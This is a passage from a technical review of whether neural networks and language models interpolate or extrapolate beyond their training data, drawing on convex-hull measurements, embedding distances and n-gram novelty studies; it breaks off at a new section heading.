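Balestriero and colleagues begin with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As printed, it states that the chance that a new point falls in the hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. They credit it to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988).

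This threshold can't be right for one new point. Bonnet and colleagues prove that the convex hull of random points in a d-dimensional ball fills the ball only when the number of points is around d^((d+1)/2), which grows faster than any exponential. In 100 dimensions, the printed formula gives about 10¹³ points, while their result gives 10¹⁰¹.

The printed threshold seems instead to be the number of points one can draw before any of them lies in the hull of the others. A rough calculation supports this. Ignoring slowly growing factors, a share of 2^(−d/2) of the ball's volume lies within 0.71 radii of the centre, and a plane at that distance cuts off about the same share. With about 2^(d/2) points, one can expect one of them to be that close to the centre and another to lie beyond its plane. From then on, the argument about planes no longer rules out that some point is in the hull of the others.

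A typical new point is much harder to enclose, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the inner 90% of the radius contains only 0.003% of the volume. The correction therefore strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, since a ball needs far more training points than their theorem suggests.

### Measurements on curves, images and embeddings

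An obvious objection is that real data don't fill all the dimensions available to them. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a photograph with thousands of pixels might be described by far fewer numbers. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data, estimating the chance of falling in the hull from 500,000 trials. They compared three cases:

- Gaussian data that vary in all d dimensions.
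- Gaussian data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, while the surrounding space grows.
- Points on a bending curve, where one number is enough to specify a position.

The number of samples needed stayed the same for the flat subspace as surrounding dimensions were added, but it grew exponentially with d for the curve, as it had in the first case. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, and a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can bend through every dimension of the space around it.

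One angle specifies any point on a circle, but the convex hull of a finite sample from the circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. A new point from the circle therefore falls outside the hull unless it coincides exactly with a sampled point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this example to argue that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

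Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They took a patch from the centre of each image, enlarged it step by step and counted how many test patches fell in the hull of the training patches. In a second version, they shrank the whole image to a few blurred pixels. Either way, the proportion inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of dimensions and was negligible long before the patch reached full size. The largest patches had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of the dimensions of an MNIST image and less than 1% of those of an ImageNet image.

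The proportion fell at different rates in the three datasets. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to differences in the number of dimensions of the smallest flat subspace that holds most of the variation. This subspace has fewer dimensions for ImageNet patches than for MNIST patches of the same size.

They then asked whether a trained network moves test images into the hull. ResNet18, an image recognition network, gives each image an embedding of 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and repeated the count. For comparison, they also multiplied the raw pixels by random weights to get 512 numbers without a network. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

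| Dataset | Pretrained ResNet18: 10 dimensions | 20 | 30 | Random projection of pixels: 10 dimensions | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95 | 52 | 14 | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR | 92 | 21 | 0 | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 | 81 | 48 | 22 |

With 10 dimensions, at least 81% of the test images are inside the hull, and with 30 at most 22% are. Some of the figures vary a good deal with the choice of dimensions, and the 52% for MNIST has a margin of 17 points. Still, the proportion clearly falls as dimensions are added, and it can't be higher for all 512, because extra coordinates never move a point into the hull. Training doesn't reliably bring more images inside. With 30 dimensions, the pretrained network has more MNIST images inside than the random projection does, but fewer from CIFAR and ImageNet.

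Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images are from the hull by searching for the weighted average of training images closest to each one. All test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, were outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units away, measured as ordinary distance between lists of pixel values. The hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. So even the farthest test image is closer to some weighted average of training images than two training images are, on average, to each other.

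The closest blend typically used only a few training images, such as 26 of the 50,000 for one test image. Moving a test image to the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the gap was not just noise. Yousefzadeh also examined a layer of a trained network that reduces each image to 64 numbers, and again found every test image outside the hull.

When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels in the images, the test images ended up much farther from the hull. The paper reports a difference of orders of magnitude, which can't hold for the farthest images, because no two points in this space are more than about 14,100 units apart. Still, the comparison suggests that real test images, though outside the hull, are close to it because they resemble the training images in ways that shuffled ones don't.

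### Strings as corners of a hypercube

To apply the definition to text, we first have to turn the text into coordinates. The simplest way is one-hot encoding, which gives each position in a string one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the token at that position is 1, and the others are 0. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a string of ten tokens has 1.28 million coordinates, ten of which are 1.

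When strings of a given length are encoded as vectors of zeros and ones, each string is a corner of a hypercube, the d-dimensional version of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. An average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every number with a positive weight is 1, and it equals 0 only if every such number is 0. If a new string were a weighted average of other strings, each string with a positive weight would therefore have to match it in every coordinate, and so be the same string.

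This argument holds however large the corpus is. Bonnet and colleagues cite a result that the hull of about 1.21^d random corners fills almost all of a d-dimensional cube. In 100 dimensions that is roughly 240 million corners, a small fraction of the total. But strings occur only at the corners, and a corner missing from the training corpus stays outside the hull even if the corpus contains all the others.

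Under this coding, "outside the hull" means "not seen word for word". A test question with one comma removed is outside the hull of a corpus that contains the original. A paraphrase of a solved problem, a new theorem and almost any random string of tokens are also outside it. The label therefore doesn't separate inputs that would be hard for a system based on approximate retrieval from easy ones.

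*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the points outside the convex hull into two groups. It does this using the affine hull, which consists of all combinations whose weights sum to one, including those with negative weights. The paper reserves "extrapolation" for points in the affine hull but outside the convex hull, and calls anything outside both "hyperpolation". Suppose the training strings are "the cat sat", "the dog sat" and "the cat ran". The code for "the dog ran" is the second plus the third minus the first, so it counts as extrapolation. "The fox ran" is hyperpolation, because the coordinate for "fox" is 0 in all three strings and therefore in every combination of them. This division separates a new arrangement of known words from a new word, but it still takes no account of meaning.

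One could object that one-hot codes are only the input format and that a language model works with embeddings. Whether new texts fall outside the hull of the embeddings depends on how many directions the embeddings vary in. If they behaved like Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions, it would take about e^500 points, or more than 10²¹⁷, to enclose most new texts, so practically every new text would be outside. If they varied in only 40 directions, about 500 million points might be enough, and a large corpus could enclose most new texts. The result would then depend on the particular model's embeddings as much as on the texts.

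Whether a single input falls inside the hull can even depend on the choice of coordinates. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked on nearby even numbers and failed on odd ones. If each number is a single coordinate, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed at interpolation. If each binary digit is a coordinate, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so all the odd numbers fall outside the hull and the same failure looks like a failure to extrapolate.

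Two-dimensional pictures of embeddings can make a point outside the convex hull look as if it were inside. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight standard methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a hypercube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, yet the drawings place many of them in the middle of the other points. So a drawing that shows a test question surrounded by training examples is not evidence that the question lies in their hull.

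### Extrapolation in a weak and a demanding sense

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* concludes that a point's position relative to the hull doesn't indicate whether a model will generalize to it, because networks perform very well on test images even though nearly all of these lie outside the hull. The conclusion is about this definition of extrapolation, although the title can be read as saying that neural networks have an impressive ability to go beyond their data. Balestriero and colleagues hope that others will construct geometric definitions that fit generalization better.

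*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the result to the models behind chatbots. It also treats extrapolation with limited error as a sign that a model has learned something and can begin to generate new texts. That conclusion does not follow from the geometry, because if practically every input is outside the hull, so are inputs on which a model only needs to recall a close match.

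A method that does little more than blend stored examples can succeed outside the hull. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment on MNIST that represented each image with 100 numbers and computed its distance to ten hulls, one for the training images of each digit. These distances alone predicted the correct label for more than 98.5% of the test images. Finding the nearest blend of stored images is close to what critics mean by approximate retrieval, so success outside the hull isn't evidence against their view.

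Yousefzadeh distinguishes two levels of extrapolation. A model trained on shoes extrapolates moderately when it classifies an unseen photograph of a shoe, because it stays within the scope of its training set. If the same model could identify tumours in liver scans, it would be extrapolating beyond that scope. The measurements concern only the first level, and Yousefzadeh explicitly doesn't claim the second. The dispute about language models mostly concerns something nearer to the second, such as whether a model can solve a problem when no document in its training corpus demonstrates the method.

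If almost all test inputs are outside the hull, a theory of how a network fills the gaps between its training points can't explain its performance on them. Yousefzadeh illustrates what such a theory leaves out with small networks that separate two groups of points in a plane. A network with 30 neurons could separate the training points perfectly, but its boundaries outside the hull depended on the training procedure.

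Freeborn recounts that Chollet had suggested in 2019 that interpolation should often be judged within the lower-dimensional structure that natural data occupy. Freeborn thinks this account and the one by Balestriero and colleagues are probably both right. The example of the circle shows that the two are compatible, because a new point on the circle is outside the hull of the old points but between two of them along the curve.

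*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) replaces the hull with a definition made for text. The definition starts from the support of the training distribution, which is the set of strings that the process behind the training data could have produced. It then measures the worst possible error that models fitting this set perfectly can make on a string at most a distance δ from the set. When δ = 0, the task counts as interpolation, and the possible error grows with δ.

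This definition can give the opposite answer to the convex hull definition. Under one-hot coding, Reizinger and colleagues' long string of a's followed by equally many b's is outside the hull if it never occurred in training, but here it counts as interpolation. For a corpus taken from the web, however, almost any sentence has some probability, so almost every test question would count as interpolation. To avoid this, one would have to exclude very improbable strings from the support, and the answer would then depend on the cutoff and on how one measures the distance between two texts.

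## Nearness to training examples in a learned space

An obvious objection to Balestriero and colleagues is that they used the wrong coordinates. A dataset's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary, can be much lower than the number of pixels. A new image can therefore lie outside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space but inside it in these fewer coordinates.

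In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a position on a line. Each neuron's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at its preferred position. The test points are all the positions between two training points, so on the line they are all inside the hull of the training points. But if we describe each position by the activity of the two neurons, the positions form a curve in the plane. The hull is then the straight segment joining the two training points, and the test points all lie off it.

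For example, suppose the activities at position x are exp(−x²) and exp(−(x − 1)²), and the training points are at 0 and 1. Their activities are (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), so the two numbers in any weighted average of them add up to 1.37. The position halfway between the training points is inside their hull on the line, but its activities are (0.78, 0.78), which add up to 1.56, so it is outside the hull of the training activities.

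### A compact space inside a trained network

Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a compact description of this kind in networks trained to sort either MNIST digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Some networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Others were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The networks differed in width or depth, but the last hidden layer, just before the output, always had 128 neurons.

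After training a network, Bonnasse-Gahot froze it and recorded the activity of these 128 neurons for the training images. A second network, called an autoencoder, was trained only to reproduce the 128 numbers after compressing them through a bottleneck of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons. The original network then classified the test images from the reconstructed activities instead of the real ones. If its accuracy stays the same, the bottleneck has preserved what the classification needs, and the bottleneck's width is an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. The method found the correct intrinsic dimension for artificial data where Bonnasse-Gahot had set it in advance.

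Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions, though the estimates are coarse because the bottleneck came in only four sizes. In these compact spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images.

This is compatible with the opposite result for the full embedding space. Balestriero and colleagues counted along straight axes of that space, whereas the coordinates of a bottleneck can follow a curved surface through the space of neural activities. As in the example with two neurons, a test image can be outside the hull when all 128 activities count and inside it when only its position on the surface counts.

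An autoencoder could make data look more interpolated than they are, like the two-dimensional drawings that Balestriero and colleagues criticize. Unlike the drawings, its reconstructions keep enough information for the network to classify the images, but this does not show whether the autoencoder preserves which points are inside the hull.

Also, a high share of images inside the hull doesn't show that a network has learned anything. With only about eight dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will usually enclose most new points from the same source. Balestriero and colleagues repeated their count for a ResNet18 with random, untrained parameters. With 10 dimensions, between 88 and 94% of the test images were inside the hull, about as many as in the trained network.

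A few dimensions are enough to preserve a trained network's accuracy, but this may be due partly to the task. A network that only has to choose one of ten labels can discard almost everything else about a picture, whereas a language model has to keep track of names, numbers, grammar and the point of the conversation, so its embeddings could have a much higher intrinsic dimension.

### Distance as a better predictor than the hull

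A new image can be inside the hull but far from any training image, or just outside the hull but very close to one. To compare being inside the hull with being near a training image, Bonnasse-Gahot needed many test images both inside and outside the hull. With the 16-dimensional bottleneck, about half the test images were inside.

In both the 16-dimensional space and the original 128-dimensional one, the closer a test image was to its nearest training image, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. Images inside the hull were closer to the training set on average than images outside, but in both groups the images the network misclassified were farther away than those it classified correctly. Bonnasse-Gahot then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the chance of a correct answer. Distance contributed the most. Being inside the hull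 helped in some cases, but not consistently across datasets and network types.

The results were similar for cosine distance and for the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class. The perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 departed from the pattern for some of these measures, but they also performed poorly. In general, better networks showed a stronger link between distance and errors.

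Bonnasse-Gahot connects this to a 2021 textbook by Chollet, which describes what networks do as local generalization, meaning that their success depends on a new input being close to training examples. On this account, performance gets worse with distance from the training examples, which can happen inside the hull as well as outside, and crossing the hull's edge has no effect in itself. Bonnasse-Gahot also calls this behaviour interpolation, although it is a different property from lying inside the hull.

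### Direct fit and dense sampling

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that local generalization can be enough for both brains and artificial networks. A scientist with few observations needs a rule that holds beyond them, but a system with millions of adjustable parameters and millions of varied examples can do without one, because most new cases will be close to old ones. Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problem.

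Their simplest demonstration uses a sine wave. They trained a network with about 180,600 parameters on 10,000 points from the wave, with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were accurate within the training range and failed outside it. They trained a second network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out exactly 3 and 4. It could continue waves at 3 and 4, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

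In another version, the curve followed the sine only between −5 and 5 and varied randomly outside that interval. The sine formula can't predict the curve there, but the first network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points well. Hasson and colleagues think the real world is more like this second curve, with no simple formula behind it. If so, a network's inability to extrapolate matters less as its training data cover more of the world.

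Besides coverage, generalization requires stable structure in the world and a system with enough capacity, a suitable training objective and some restraint on fitting noise. Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network memorized images with randomly shuffled labels and then failed on new images. The same network generalized well when trained on the same images with the correct labels, because only those labels had a regular relation to the images.

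Hasson and colleagues' main practical example is FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It also works on people who were not in the training set. They expect that if the developers had left out East Asian faces, the network would recognize those faces poorly, as people often do with faces of groups they rarely meet. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) takes its simulations as evidence that direct fit is a viable way for animals to learn to see, which is weaker than evidence that brains learn this way.

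Dense sampling is difficult when data vary in many dimensions. 10,000 points can easily cover a line from −5 to 5, but Hasson and colleagues suggest that faces may vary in more than 100 dimensions. If faces behaved like Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, the closest of 200 million training images would be about two thirds as far from a new face as the average image is. Blending such distant neighbours would not identify anyone. Either faces vary in far fewer dimensions, or the network makes most of the differences between them irrelevant.

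Hasson and colleagues extend the account to language, using the example of GPT-2, which learned from 8 million documents. They hold that the density and diversity of the training examples limit what such a model can do. Text is even harder to cover with examples than faces are. A solved problem in the corpus could be close to one of Corrêa and colleagues' large Blocksworld problems only in how it is solved, and a model would have to recognize that shared method to make use of the solved problem.

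### Nearness as a product of training

Whether an input is "close to the training data" therefore depends on the learned representation as well as on the data. FaceNet's developers trained for closeness directly, using an objective that moved images of the same person together and images of different people apart. The network reduces each image from 145,200 pixel values to 128 numbers. In raw pixels, two photographs of one person in different light may be farther apart than photographs of two people in the same light. In the learned space, the two photographs of the same person are close together because the network has learned to produce similar outputs despite the change in lighting.

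In the sine wave example, whether a test point is near the training data can depend on the space in which we measure distance. The point x = 10 is far outside the training range, and the network got such points wrong. But a sine wave repeats every 2π, so it has the same value at x = 10 as at x = 10 − 4π, or about −2.57, which is inside the range. If a network represented each x by its position within the cycle, the two points would coincide and the nearest training example would supply the right answer. We could then say that the network "only interpolates", even though it had learned that the wave repeats, which is the fact needed to extrapolate it.

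Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the networks that generalize best are those whose representations place new samples close to the training set, and treats this as evidence that they work by interpolation and have trouble going beyond a local area. But the compact space comes from a network that has already been trained, and placing new images near the right training images is most of what a classifier has to learn. So the finding also fits the view that the network has learned the structure of the task, and that interpolation describes the result of that learning.

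Using the last hidden layer makes this problem worse, because the network has already grouped images by class there. If an image is far from every group, the network has failed to sort it, so the distance partly measures the network's own uncertainty. The distance to the nearest training image of the correct class is even less independent of the network's prediction, because a misclassified image is likely to be far from the correct class in the layer that determines the label. An early layer, or a measure of similarity fixed before training, would give a stronger test.

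*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a related result using a different measure, which treats two images as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs for both in similar ways. A network trained on handwritten MNIST digits was fairly accurate on seven of the ten printed digits and poor on the other three, and accuracy was higher where similarity to the training data was higher. This extends the pattern to images from another source, but the measure again comes from the trained network.

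Still, the claim of local generalization could have turned out to be false. A network might have learned a representation that works far beyond the examples it was learned from, as position within the cycle would for the sine wave. The networks in these experiments did not, so the objection doesn't weaken the evidence for their limits. It does show that a model may have had something to work out even when the new input was near an old one in its representation.

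### Distance in language models

The measurements that link distance to accuracy come from small image classifiers. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures the distance between test questions and a language model's pretraining corpus in the model's own representations, and compares it with the model's accuracy. The size and secrecy of most pretraining corpora are reasons to use other reference data. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model would probably perform unevenly on its own pretraining data, so closeness to these data might not indicate a correct answer.

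Researchers have instead measured the distance to smaller sets of examples, hoping to detect wrong answers. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the model's embedding of an answer, μ is the average embedding in the reference set, and the matrix Σ describes how widely that set spreads in each direction. A deviation counts for less in directions where the reference set itself varies a lot.

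The results are poor when the distance is measured for a whole answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 ways of detecting unsupported or otherwise faulty answers, using three models and four tasks. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and so was a version that also accounts for the distance to a background collection of text. They suggest that a false answer need not look unusual in the model's representations, because it comes from the same model as a true one.

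This isn't a direct test of local generalization. The reference set had only 1,000 examples from each task, and the models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, were several generations old. The Mahalanobis distance also measures how far an answer is from the centre of the whole set of examples, so an answer can be far from the centre but close to one of the examples. Bonnasse-Gahot used the distance to the nearest example.

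Vazhentsev and colleagues likewise found that whole-answer distances were mostly no better than chance on eleven datasets, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, where the distances were informative but no better than the probability the model gave its answer. Distances worked much better when the researchers computed one for each token, averaged them, and used only tokens from the model's good answers as the reference set. On two of the datasets, leaving out the bad answers raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

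Their best methods combined distances from all layers with the answer's probability, using a regression trained on graded answers. These methods were less accurate on tasks absent from the regression's training data. They detect how closely the model's behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is right, and this resemblance can be high even for a question unlike anything in the pretraining corpus.

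A language model's internal state can be used to predict whether the model will succeed at a task, without measuring distance to training examples. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a simple classifier, or probe, that predicts from a model's state after it reads a programming task whether its first attempt will be correct. The researchers trained the probe on tasks with known outcomes, using 444 tasks in all. Prompt length alone was somewhat predictive, so they also tested a version with its linear effect removed. The probe learns whatever pattern separates successes from failures, which need not be closeness to training examples.

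Nearness does matter for probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences transferred better from one set of sentences to another when the language model represented the two sets similarly. This looks like local generalization, but the accuracy is that of the probe, a small classifier with a known training set, not the language model's.

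Two other studies come close to the missing measurement. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates the similarity of training examples to the similarity of their losses in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but it doesn't compare training examples with test questions. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) matches groups of training data to benchmark questions and finds that performance on the questions improves some time after the model has memorized the related data. However, it matches them using a separate embedding model, so it doesn't measure distances in the language model's own space.

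Olmo 3's public corpus would allow a direct measurement, though it would take considerable resources. Comparing layers would be most informative. If a test question had close neighbours in the corpus only in the later layers, the model's processing would have brought them together. Close neighbours in the earliest layers would be more consistent with simple retrieval.

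## Shared wording: how much of a text already occurs in the training corpus

Shared wording is easier to check than closeness between embeddings, because anyone with access to the training corpus can search it without using a model. The usual measure is n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-grams that occur at least once in the corpus. The other n-grams are novel. Overlap falls as n grows, because a long run of words can occur in the corpus only if every shorter run inside it does too.

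Suppose the whole corpus is "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran", and the text to check is "the cat saw the dog". All five words occur in the corpus, so the overlap for n = 1 is 100%. Of the four pairs of adjacent words, only "cat saw" doesn't occur, so the overlap for n = 2 is 75%. None of the three runs of three words occurs, so the overlap for n = 3 is 0%.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end of the corpus, and the suffix array lists all positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For the nine-word corpus it looks like this:

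| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat and the dog ran |

To look up "the dog", a program starts in the middle of the list, at rank 5. The entry there begins with "ran", which comes before "the dog" alphabetically, so the program rules out ranks 1 to 5 and looks at rank 7. That entry begins with "the cat", which also comes too early, leaving ranks 8 and 9. Both begin with "the dog", so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 7 and 1. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so finding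 each of them in a corpus of ten trillion tokens takes only about 43 steps.

Infini-gram indexes corpora with five trillion tokens in total. The index takes 7 bytes per token and stays on disk, and counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same index to compare a model's whole answer with its training corpus. For Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that corpus contains 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The system finds the longest runs in the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, keeps those that are long and made up of uncommon tokens, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

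In one example, Olmo 2 solved a mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled this step or calculated it, and we can't tell which from the match. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. Exact search also misses sources that are worded differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes an index for trillions of tokens that also accepts words with similar meanings, but only in the same order.

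*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) replaces the sorted list with an automaton, a network of states connected by arrows labelled with pieces of the corpus. The program reads the text one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If there is none, it drops tokens from the start of the current match until one fits. This gives the length of the longest run ending at each position that occurs in the corpus. For "the cat saw the dog", the lengths are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. No length reaches 3, so every run of three words is novel. The search time doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, but the index takes up 29 bytes per token, about four times as much as a suffix array.

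### How much models copy

An early study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), compared models' continuations of unseen documents with the human ones. In the text from three models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, 2 to 3% of word pairs were novel, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of three words, 17 to 22% were novel in the models' text and 31% in the human text. For runs of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The models mostly used familiar short phrases but arranged them in new ways. In one model's text, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence.

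But GPT-2, the fourth model, sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training corpus. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models copy at such length when a passage occurs many times in the corpus. The Wikipedia corpus, for example, has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and these articles share many sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the corpus.

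Merrill and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. They first compared its output with the held-out part of the Pile, but a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training part, and 2.4% matched it over their full length of up to 1,000 tokens. A random held-out sample can therefore contain a lot of text that isn't new, so the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date.

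In the largest Pythia model's output, 8% of token pairs were novel, against 5% in these human texts, but 93% of ten-token runs were novel, against 98% in the human texts. McCoy and colleagues had found the reverse pattern. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The way each group generated text may also explain part of it. McCoy and colleagues let a model choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, while Merrill and colleagues let it choose among all tokens, which produces more unusual pairs.

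Merrill and colleagues also averaged the length of the longest matching run over all positions in a text. Setting the temperature (last row of the table) below its normal value of 1 makes a model produce its most likely tokens more often.

| Source of the text | Average longest match (tokens) | Longest match found (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from after the Pile | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.18 | 187 |
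| Pythia, 410 million | 4.61 | 191 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 5.07 | 270 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 6.19 | 376 |
| Pythia, 12 billion, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |

Larger models copied more, and favouring likely tokens increased copying even more. A few very long matches can raise the average a lot, so the table doesn't show that a typical sentence from the largest model contains much more copied text than one written by a person. Many of the long matches were boilerplate, such as 64 tokens from a software licence that occur about 45,000 times in the Pile. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that licences are common among the passages that a small Olmo 2 model can complete from memory.

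By the same average, the smallest models' wording was more original than people's. This doesn't show that they were better at going beyond their training corpus, because a weak model can produce new strings simply by writing badly.

### Why new wording is cheap

Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so a fair count of possible new wording should include only plausible strings. Even if each token has only ten plausible choices, there are 10²⁰ plausible strings of twenty tokens. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens can contain at most 10¹³ of them, one for each starting position. At most one plausible string in ten million can therefore occur in the corpus, and a program that picked among the ten choices at random would almost always write a twenty-token string that isn't there.

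Real writing is more predictable than this, because earlier tokens almost determine some of the later ones. Merrill and colleagues made a more cautious estimate, assuming that nine out of ten tokens are at least as uncertain as a choice among three or four equally likely options. Even then, almost all runs of 23 or more tokens should be absent from the Pile unless someone copied them. A match of that length is therefore good evidence of copying, quotation or boilerplate, but the lack of one is expected from almost any writer.

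A model can produce new wording just by recombining short pieces of its corpus. Every three-word run that a literal n-gram model with n = 3 writes occurs in the corpus, but the model can move from one document to another wherever they share two consecutive words, so most of its longer passages are new. Pythia's output could therefore come from approximate retrieval even though 93% of its ten-token runs are novel. The figure does show that Pythia doesn't mostly return stored passages, but Kambhampati never claimed that models do this.

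*Infini-gram* includes an n-gram model that predicts by literal lookup. It finds the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts the next token from what followed that ending there. Using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, with documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts removed, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a conventional model with n = 5. When the matching ending had at least 15 tokens, the larger model was right more than 75% of the time. Lookup can therefore predict a good deal of ordinary prose, but it is insufficient for about half of the tokens.

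Later studies have tried to distinguish text that is both new and good from text that is only new. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores text by the harmonic mean of its share of unseen n-grams and a quality rating from GPT-4o, so the score is low if either value is low. In lines of poetry by a post-trained Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, 71% of the five-token n-grams were unseen, against 36% in human lines, and the quality ratings were about the same. On problems that required an inventive use of everyday objects, the model's solutions had a similar share of unseen n-grams to the human ones (56% against 60%) but a lower quality rating (0.62 against 0.91). Raising the temperature produced more unseen n-grams until the text deteriorated.

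In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short stories by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. Expressions with more unusual wording were more likely to count as creative, but the writers did not judge the expression creative in about 91% of the ratings in the top quarter for n-gram novelty. That percentage was bound to be high, because they rated only about 7% of all expressions as original. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, which is a more informative result. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of common phrases and gets its effect from the story around it. More novel wording also tended to fit the context worse in text by Olmo models, but not in human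 text.

The measure can also make a text look more original than it is. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare the meaning of text from the small SmolLM models with that of their pretraining corpora. They found reuse over much longer passages than n-gram studies had suggested. Text the models wrote to continue a human document was roughly as close to the corpus as new human writing, and text they wrote without a prompt was closer.

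### Completing texts that are not in the corpus

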